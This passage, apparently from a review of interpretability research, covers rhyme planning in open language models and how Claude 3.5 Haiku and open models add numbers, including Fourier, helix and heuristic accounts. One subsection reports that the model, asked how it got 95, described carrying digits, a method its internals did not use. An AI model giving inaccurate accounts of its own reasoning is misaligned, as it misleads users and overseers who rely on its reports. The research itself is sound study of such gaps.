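| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the rhyme information encoded at the newline. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also encoded the rhyme there, but they barely used that information and continued to rely on the earlier rhyme word. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a model can encode a future rhyme without using it. A probe could easily have supported a false claim about planning in two of the best-known open model families.

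Ma and Rui tracked how rhyme information moves through Gemma-3-27B by patching one layer at a time. Changing the rhyme word worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, and its effect peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. They traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend from the newline almost exclusively to the rhyme word. Patching only the path through these five heads redirected 57 per cent of lines, close to the effect of replacing everything at the newline. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

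The 63 per cent is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. The difference between models is much larger than that uncertainty, though, and a separate steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds gave the same pattern. It is less certain what information the newline carries in Gemma-3-27B. Heads that copy from the rhyme word could be passing on its sound, and the patching experiment counted any word with the right rhyme as a success. That experiment shows that the model prepares for a rhyme in advance, but not that it has picked "appear".

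Gemma3 27B can rhyme using either the newline or the last word. It could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues blocked later words from attending to one of the two, and it failed only when they blocked both.

### What small models do with the same couplet

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The model wrote a rhyming line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the study found no sign of planning in the circuit. Suppressing the "habit" features didn't change the earlier words, whereas similar suppression in Claude had. The working hypothesis is that Gemma improvises, combining cues from sound and subject late in the line.

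Jacopin has studied small models in the most detail, and he has changed his interpretation of them. In April 2026, his *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported that the planning site found in Claude also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, steering worked at only one position. In his September paper, he points out that this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing rhyme word, where steering could also work if the model were improvising.

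The September study repeated the test on seven combinations of four small models and several open transcoders. In every combination, steering was effective at one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt. Steering made the injected word likely enough to noticeably affect the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Steering at the newlines had no effect on the rhyme.

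These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had no line left to plan. Jacopin ran a second experiment in which the prompt ended at a newline and the model had to write the whole next line, producing 8,640 lines in all. In one Gemma combination, injecting "around" at the newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the injection's effect on the rhyme had gone by the end of the line. A typical result, "Around the town, she went about", still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

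One objection is that Jacopin may have steered the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a line that Claude had written. Jacopin couldn't do this with the open transcoders on his hardware, so he searched for features whose output promotes rhyming words. This search tends to find features that promote a word as the immediate next output, and it could miss features that represent a word the model will use later. In the model's ordinary run, the features he steered weren't active at the position where steering worked.

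Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't need features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and swapped all the activity at the newline that followed. In Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 generated lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch, and this difference is well within chance. The experiment could have detected a switch rate of 1.4 per cent. The activity at the two newlines did differ, so the model had encoded something about the word there but again did not use it for the rhyme.

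He calls the result a boundary condition and not a refutation. Models may begin to choose a rhyme at the newline at some size between 2.6 billion parameters and that of the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. This reading is fair, but the patching result covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these prompts to be worth testing.

### Size, model family and training

Size explains only part of the pattern. In Qwen-3, planning for "an" appears gradually as models grow, and couplets show the beginnings of the same trend. But Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the newline, while Llama-3.1-70B, nearly eight times larger, does not. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and newline at the end of a line into one token, while Gemma2 9B keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma-3 models do too, and they don't use the newline. Ma and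 Rui do not identify the cause.

Whether a model plans may depend on how it was trained. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary next-token training does little to encourage planning, because the text always supplies the correct next word. A model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" is given the "an" before it predicts the following word. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. This is still a hypothesis, but Maar and colleagues found that models trained further to follow instructions generally showed more planning than their base versions.

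Comparisons across model families need some caution. When Jacopin repeated part of the 23-model study, the steering vector was about ten times longer in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 3B, so multiplying both vectors by 1.5 doesn't steer the two models equally strongly. This weakens any ranking of the models by their response to steering, but not the finding that a given model's rhymes can be steered.

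Evidence from larger models still comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that turns a model's activity into ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description of the activity, a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description, and training rewards a close match. For the carrot couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity mention "rabbit" as the planned ending before the model writes it. Like a probe's output, such a description is only a reading of the activity, and *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that descriptions can contain false claims. The stronger evidence is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could redirect the couplet by intervening at the newline. The newline therefore matters in two Claude models, but no outside group has been able to repeat either experiment.

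The "an accountant" example is in some ways better evidence than the rabbit against the popular claim that a language model can't look ahead. It comes from a model that anyone can download, and it is backed by hundreds of examples and controls for the obvious alternatives. The claim more accurately describes the way many models write verse. Qwen-3 usually starts its second line without a clear ending planned and retrieves the rhyme sound when the line is nearly over, much as a sceptic would have guessed. Readers can't tell this from the poems, since Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B both write couplets that rhyme, and only patching revealed that one of them passes the rhyme through the newline.

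## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

A sum has one right answer, whereas a model writing a rhyme can choose among several words. Most people also learn the same method of adding at school. Even so, people often claim that addition is hard for language models, according to *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, a post from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, it estimates the size of the total and separately uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out the last digit. This differs from three popular accounts of how chatbots add: that they have memorised the answers, that they imitate the look of arithmetic without having a method, and that they add column by column and carry digits, as they tend to claim when a user asks.

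### What the behaviour of models suggested

The best behavioural evidence for memorisation comes from a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, cited in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). The study found that models were significantly more accurate on numbers that appear more often in their training data. A general method of addition should work as well on rare numbers as on common ones.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports some evidence against memorisation. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test, written with either "+" or "plus", and found only 17 (0.8 per cent). Yet GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions right when the prompt included worked examples, so it can't have copied many of those answers from text in that form. But the search would have missed sums laid out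 in columns or tables, and it didn't cover two-digit sums, which are much easier to memorise because there are far fewer of them.

The imitation account resembles the argument of *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a 2023 *New Yorker* essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. As Willison (2023) summarises it in a blog post of the same title, ChatGPT is like a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail, and it fills the gaps with grammatical text. A model that added numbers this way would give plausible answers of about the right size, but it could not reliably get every digit right.

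GPT-3's results on longer numbers seemed to fit this. Its accuracy was 100 per cent on two-digit additions, but only 25 to 26 per cent on four-digit additions and subtractions and 9 to 10 per cent on five-digit ones. People who know the school method also make more mistakes with longer numbers, but they don't usually get nine out of ten five-digit problems wrong.

However, a model can compress its training data and still have a method. In response to the compression view, *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, argues that compression may be how a model forms the internal representations that guide its behaviour. In arithmetic, a few rules and a small table take up much less room than 10,000 separate answers, so a model under pressure to save space might well learn the rules and the table instead.

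GPT-3's mistakes give some support to the carrying account. The model often failed to carry a 1, which its developers took as a sign that it was attempting the computation rather than looking up the answer in a memorised table. But a model that had memorised only the one-digit sums, and applied them to each column separately, would make the same mistake.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers every two-digit addition correctly, so there are no mistakes to study, but the three accounts predict different activity inside the model. If it has memorised the answer to 36 + 59, it should have activity specific to that pair of numbers. If it carries, some of its activity should represent the carried 1, and suppressing that activity should tend to change the answer from 95 to 85. If it only imitates arithmetic, its activity should favour numbers of roughly the right size, but nothing should reliably determine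 the last digit.

### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature in the graph represents, they ran the model on all 10,000 prompts that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active the feature was at the equals sign.

They display the results as an operand plot, a square grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each of the 10,000 cells is one sum, and its colour shows the feature's activity. The pattern usually makes the feature's role clear:

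| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes parallel to one side | One of the two numbers | A number near 57 |
| A diagonal band | The size of the total | A total near 92 |
| Regularly spaced dots | The last digits of both numbers | A 6 and a 9 |
| A single dot | One particular sum | Only 36 + 59 |

Each diagonal represents a total because moving one cell along it adds 1 to one number and subtracts 1 from the other. A memorised sum would appear as a single dot, but none of the features the researchers describe for this prompt has that pattern. Even the feature for the final answer is active for every total ending in 95, which includes all 96 pairs that add up to 95 and the four that add up to 195.

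The plots show how a feature responds to every possible input of this kind, so they revealed several errors in labels based on sample texts. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of the numbers that tended to follow it in ordinary text. The plot showed that the feature responds to a 6 plus a 9, so it represents only one way to get a final 5.

### Two routes to 95

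One route in the graph works with the approximate sizes of the numbers. Features for "add something near 57" feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for a total near 92.

The other route uses only the numbers' last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 and a number ending in 6 feed into a lookup feature for that combination, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The full diagram also has a route of intermediate precision, so the usual description of two pathways is a slight simplification.

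Claude 3.5 Haiku writes 95 as a single token, so it has to settle both digits in one forward pass. Both routes contribute to the score of each possible answer. Roughly, the score of a number $n$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(n) \approx R(n) + D(n),$$

where $R(n)$ is high if $n$ is close to the estimate and $D(n)$ is high if $n$ has the right last digit. The estimate favours 91, 92, 93 and their neighbours, while the last digit favours 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 and beyond. Only 95 gets strong support from both.

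A rough estimate is enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5. If the total lies between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The estimate of 92 is off by three, but 95 is still the nearest number ending in 5, as it is for any estimate above 90 and below 100.

This also shows how a model can add without carrying. The tens digits alone, 3 and 5, put the total anywhere from 80 (30 + 50) to 98 (39 + 59), so a last digit of 5 could mean either 85 or 95. The school method chooses between them by carrying a 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses the approximate size of the whole numbers, 36 and something near 60, which places the total in the nineties before it takes the last digit into account.

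The same method would get harder as numbers get longer. Two five-digit numbers can add up to almost 200,000, but the model would still have to estimate the total to within a range of ten, or take further steps to work out the middle digits. We should therefore expect accuracy to fall with length whether a model uses this method or imitation. GPT-3 may have added in some other way, but its poor results on long numbers were weaker evidence for the imitation account than they seemed.

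### Why the model needs a lookup table

The model needs a separate feature for 6 plus 9. A single feature that detects any total ending in 5 would be simpler, but Ameisen and colleagues show that a network of this type can't build one in a single step.

A feature becomes active when its combined input is above a threshold. If the input consists of one contribution from each number, it can be written as

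$$f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b),$$

with the threshold absorbed into the terms so that the feature is active whenever $f$ is positive. Suppose a feature is meant to detect totals of exactly 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3, which is 4, or to 2 + 4, which is 6.

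So the model needs an intermediate step. Lookup features respond to particular combinations, and later features collect the combinations that give the same result. For example, the features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 plus 9 and the feature for 7 plus 8. A complete table of last digits has only 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the two digits doesn't matter.

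The transcoder used to find these features has the same constraint as the model, so it would naturally find lookup features. The graph therefore needed checking against the original model.

### Disrupting one route at a time

Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppressed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for the final digit of either number, the whole last-digit route weakened, including the lookup feature and the features for totals ending in 5, but the features for a total near 92 stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for the approximate size of either number, the estimate weakened but the last-digit route was unaffected.

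The model's answers changed in a similar way. With the features for the final 6 suppressed, it confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the final 8 matches 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

Those two answers can't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 would also carry a 1. The activity inside the model is better evidence. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the ones column, so disrupting the ones column should disrupt the tens digit too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate of the total depended little on the last digits. Suppressing the lookup feature also spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still has an estimate but has lost the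 digit that makes it exact.

The imitation account is partly right. One of the two routes only approximates the sum, and a model with that route alone would give answers that were about the right size but often wrong. The account omits the other route, which determines the last digit precisely.

The experiments are less decisive about whether memorised sums play a minor role. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, which could hide a small contribution from a stored answer. In a broader analysis of how addition features connect, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts, which would have excluded any feature for a single sum. They did not apply this filter to the graph for 36 + 59, though, and the interventions show that the routes in that graph strongly affect the answer.

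### The same lookup feature in texts without a sum

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, where the earlier measurement periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest one had started at minute 6. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end of that period, which was minute 45. In a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, the feature was active at $35,820, which came after $26,880.

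The most thoroughly studied case is a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the next item is the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from the simple addition prompts. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

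A model could also have memorised that volume 36 of *Polymer* came out in 1995. To test whether the lookup feature affected the year, the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. If the model had recalled the date from memory, replacing a feature for adding last digits should not have caused this change.

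The model can also use such a sum as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write 9, but other features respond to the further step in the expression and help later parts of the network use the 9 in the multiplication.

All this makes it very unlikely that the model relies on a table of whole sums. An entry for "36 + 59" would be no help with a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts 39 minutes, or with the date of a journal. The lookup feature helps with all of them because it stores only what they share, a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. That feature is still memorised arithmetic, because the model has learned that 6 and 9 give a final 5 and doesn't count up from 6 to 15. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people also know their one-digit sums by heart. The claim that chatbots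 have memorised their sums is therefore right about one-digit sums, but wrong about how this model adds larger numbers.

It is less clear how the model determines when to add. Before the lookup feature can help with a citation, the model has to identify the journal, retrieve its approximate founding date and treat the volume number as something to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work.

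### The model's own explanation

The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "What is 36+59?" in one word, and it replied "95". When they asked how it got that, it described the school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the answer "95" in the conversation to check whether the model had used a different method there than for the bare sum. They found the same set of features, with the same estimate and the same lookup. The model's explanation described a valid way to get 95, but not the method the model had used.

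Anthropic suggests that the mismatch "may reflect" differences in how the model learns the two skills. On this account, the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, which describe carrying. It learns to do arithmetic as training adjusts its weights to make right answers more likely, and nothing in that process requires the resulting method to match the written explanations. The experiment shows that the model's explanation was wrong about this sum, but it doesn't directly test why.

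The explanation was also poor evidence that the model carries digits. A model that had memorised every sum could have given the same reply, because the reply depends on what people have written about addition.

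## Rival accounts of arithmetic inside open models

Researchers have studied addition in several open models as well as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and have reached seemingly incompatible conclusions about the open models. Some say the models run a trigonometric algorithm. Others say the models run no algorithm and rely on a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each help with some sums. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the earlier literature into these two camps.

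The two camps describe much the same mechanism for addition. They studied some of the same models and found similar patterns in them, and they disagree mainly about how organised those patterns are.

### Waves in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave the first detailed account in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They took GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, and trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 per cent of held-out sums right. They then used the logit lens to read the model's top prediction after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the answer. If the model had been retrieving stored answers, the prediction should have changed abruptly to the right number at some layer.

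The researchers found that parts of the network contributed to the answer in two ways. For 15 + 93, some raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers.

Fourier analysis can describe both kinds because it writes any pattern of scores as a sum of waves. A wave with a period of 2 peaks at every second number, so it can favour even numbers. One with a period of 10 can favour numbers ending in 8. A wave several hundred numbers long favours a broad region. GPT-2-XL used long waves and a few short ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

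Zhou and colleagues then removed the long or the short waves from parts of the network and measured its accuracy again:

| Waves removed from | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 36% | 98% |
| Attention | 99% | 78% |
| Both | 6% | 27% |

The errors fit this account. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 and still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention mainly works out remainders. The claim about attention is less clear-cut, because removing the short waves from both parts did far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The MLPs must therefore also contribute to the remainders.

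The short waves came from GPT-2's original training on ordinary text, not from its extra training on addition. The same network trained on addition from scratch developed no short waves. It reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent in all five runs when it was given the number-token vectors from a model already trained on a lot of text.

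### Numbers on a helix

A model that represents numbers as waves also needs a way to get from the waves for 15 and 93 to those for 108. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed one in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and gave them no extra training on sums. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

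They model the activity at a number's token as

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the number, $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activity, and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry places the number on a line. Each pair of cosine and sine places it on a circle, which the numbers go round once every $T$ steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring.

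The model would add two numbers by rotating each circle like the hand of a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method in a small network that was trained only on modular addition and runs several of these clocks at once at different speeds. Kantamneni and Tegmark call it the Clock algorithm, the name already used in work on small networks.

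On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 15 is therefore at 180 degrees, the position for a final 5, and 93 is at 108 degrees, the position for a final 3. The two angles add up to 288 degrees, which is the position for a final 8. The model stores cosines and sines, not angles, so it would need an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

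With these angles, the right-hand side is $(-1)(-0.309) - (0)(0.951) = 0.309$, the cosine of 288 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The circle with a period of 100 narrows the answer to 8 or 108, and the line must then distinguish between them. The method carries no digits because each circle turns independently of the others.

### How well the helix holds up

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number's token with the value their formula gives for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Patching in the model's real activity for the right number raised it by 8.34, and a summary of the activity with as many dimensions as the helix, made by principal component analysis (PCA), raised it by 6.13. PCA keeps the directions along which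 the activity varies most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The finding for the numbers being added also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices representing the two numbers being added to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the total, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

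The evidence that models represent numbers as helices is stronger than the evidence that they add them with the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers being added and for their sum, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the trigonometric identity that would connect them. Some other calculation, even a lookup table, could produce the same output from the same input.

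The helix also fits some cases worse than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the total explained less of the answer than in the other two, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses additional methods. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than PCA on dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving $x - a = 0$, so it leaves out something about numbers that matters for those tasks.

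GPT-J probably uses circles as well as a number line because the line alone is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, and the fit was very close ($R^2$ = 0.997). But adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80 per cent right. Small errors in position on the line are enough to turn 72 into 73. The two numbers are easier to tell apart on the circle with a period of 2, where they are on opposite sides.

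### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual neurons and came to a different conclusion. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards and only at the last token. They measured how much each neuron in those layers affected the answer, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer most arithmetic problems correctly.

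They plotted when each of these neurons was active and found that most followed a simple rule:

| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | Answer between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | First number is even |
| Pattern | Certain digits match | 1 in the hundreds place, 2 in the units |
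| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Promotes 0 in subtraction |
| Multi-result | The answer to a division is one of a few values | 4, 5 or 7 |

For 226 − 68, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of 158, as do neurons with other matching rules. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they make 158 the most likely. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule. They counted a match when the rule predicted at least 60 per cent of the sums that most activated the neuron.

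Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the rules matter. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on the sums that rule applies to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. In the second, they removed neurons whose rules applied to a given sum, which lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

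"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models it tested use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a bag of heuristics, meaning many memorised rules that each cover part of the problem. The experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter and that their labels are informative, but weaker evidence that no algorithm is present. The researchers classified the neurons one at a time, and each part of a well-organised method might also look like a simple rule when examined alone.

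### One neuron under two descriptions

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined neurons in GPT-J, and their results make it possible to compare the two accounts directly. The input to each important neuron rises and falls in waves as the numbers change, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A simplified neuron of this kind might receive the input

$$N(a,b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a+b-8)\right).$$

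The input is highest when the total ends in 8. Because a neuron responds little to low inputs, this one would be active mainly for totals ending in or near 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle with a period of 10, while Nikankin and colleagues would label it a pattern rule about the last digit. Similarly, a neuron that reads the circle with a period of 2 would follow a modulo rule for even or odd totals, and one that reads a long wave would appear to follow a range rule.

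*Addition in Four Movements* lists Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix as evidence for an algorithm and Zhou and colleagues' waves as evidence for heuristics, although the helix and the waves share most of their short periods. This illustrates how much the classification depends on the description.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a single MLP in a Llama model. Setting 28 of its neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Zeroing all the other neurons in that layer instead cut accuracy only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form clusters by period. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers also writes to directions that encode a circle with a period of 10. Each neuron could be mistaken for a heuristic on its own, but together they move numbers around circles, as the Clock account requires.

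The model also uses this group of 28 neurons outside arithmetic. The group includes all but one of the neurons that mattered for questions about months, weekdays and hours. *A Geometric Calculator*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that training favours this kind of reuse across related tasks because a network has a limited number of parameters.

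Some neurons fit the bag of heuristics better than the wave account. A rule that the two numbers are equal depends on the difference between them, which the waves for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ don't capture. Nikankin and colleagues also included remainders on division by numbers such as 7 and 13, which aren't among the helix's periods. For addition, though, neurons for equal numbers seem to be rare. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, sorted the important addition neurons in Llama-3-8B by the same method. On plain sums, 808 matched a digit pattern in the answer, 596 a remainder of the answer and 387 a range for the answer, with some neurons counted more than once. None matched the rule for equal numbers. So most of the rules these neurons matched concern the size and digits of the total, much as the wave account would predict.

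The two accounts are therefore best understood as describing one mechanism at two levels, at least for addition in these models. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues had credited small networks with different algorithms, but the networks seemed to share one when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at whole groups of neurons. The case is weaker for other operations. The helix did poorly on multiplication and division, and in Nikankin and colleagues' study, roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. A bag of heuristics may describe those operations better.

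### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model with a general method of adding should use it however the user phrases the problem, but phrasing affects accuracy. Llama-3-8B gets 75 per cent of multiplications right when they are written in symbols, 97 per cent when they are written as Python code and 65 per cent when they are written as word problems.

Naganna and colleagues looked for the important neurons in each of the three formats and selected those common to all of them. They tested this shared set in the later layers of Llama-3-8B. With only the shared neurons active, the model kept most of its performance on addition and subtraction. Removing them severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

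They then took problems the model solved in words or code but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers infer that the formats share one circuit and that the failures come from differences in its activity. That is plausible, but the copied activity comes from late layers of a run on the same two numbers, so copying it may simply transfer a finished answer. The experiment shows that the formats share a way of representing and reading out the answer. It is weaker evidence about why the symbolic version failed, because the fault may lie earlier, for example in the attention heads that bring the numbers together.

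The labels of the shared neurons were also less stable than the neurons. Only 54 per cent of the addition neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31 per cent. Partial agreement was well above chance, but a label such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" may describe a neuron accurately for plain sums and only roughly for word problems.

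### Sums and the weights that store memorised text

Unlike these studies, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether arithmetic depends on the same weights as memorised text. It does so in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a given direction. Reciting a memorised passage can depend heavily on a few directions, but these differ between passages, so their curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many texts rely on have higher average curvature. The researchers therefore removed the directions with the lowest average curvature from the MLPs in three layers. On a set of passages that the model had recited almost perfectly, exact recitation fell to 3.4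 per cent.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage could be specific to arithmetic. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

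This is the best internal evidence that chatbots memorise their sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that the model may instead need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. A finely tuned set of circles would be useful for numbers and little else, so it could also depend on directions that look flat across ordinary text. If the model recited sums as it recites passages, its arithmetic should have collapsed about as much as its recitation did, but it kept about two-thirds or more of its performance.

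### What counts as an algorithm

Part of the disagreement is over the word "algorithm", which usually means a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input it is meant to handle. Nikankin and colleagues have something like column addition in mind, and they count Llama-3-8B's mistakes as evidence against its having an algorithm. But a sound procedure can still give wrong answers if its parts are imprecise. More than 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace this to the last stage, where the waves also strongly support other numbers with the right final digit. A bag of rules about size and last digits could produce the same errors.

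A better test is whether one formula predicts what a model's parts do. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers, and it still worked in patching experiments on the other 20 per cent. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with values from their fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the original inputs. This is more order than "bag of heuristics" suggests, though it leaves a good deal unexplained.

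Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) take the most sceptical view in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, the closest to the popular claim that chatbots only imitate arithmetic. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers. The models soon got more than 95 per cent of first and last digits right, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 per cent for the longer problems. The researchers argue that the models learn shortcuts that predict an output digit from a few input digits. For instance, the last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8.

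This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it can't show which method produced them. The middle digits of a product depend on more of the input digits and on carries, so a model that had only partly learned long multiplication would struggle with them too. Deng and colleagues have good evidence about which digits are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that the models lack a method.

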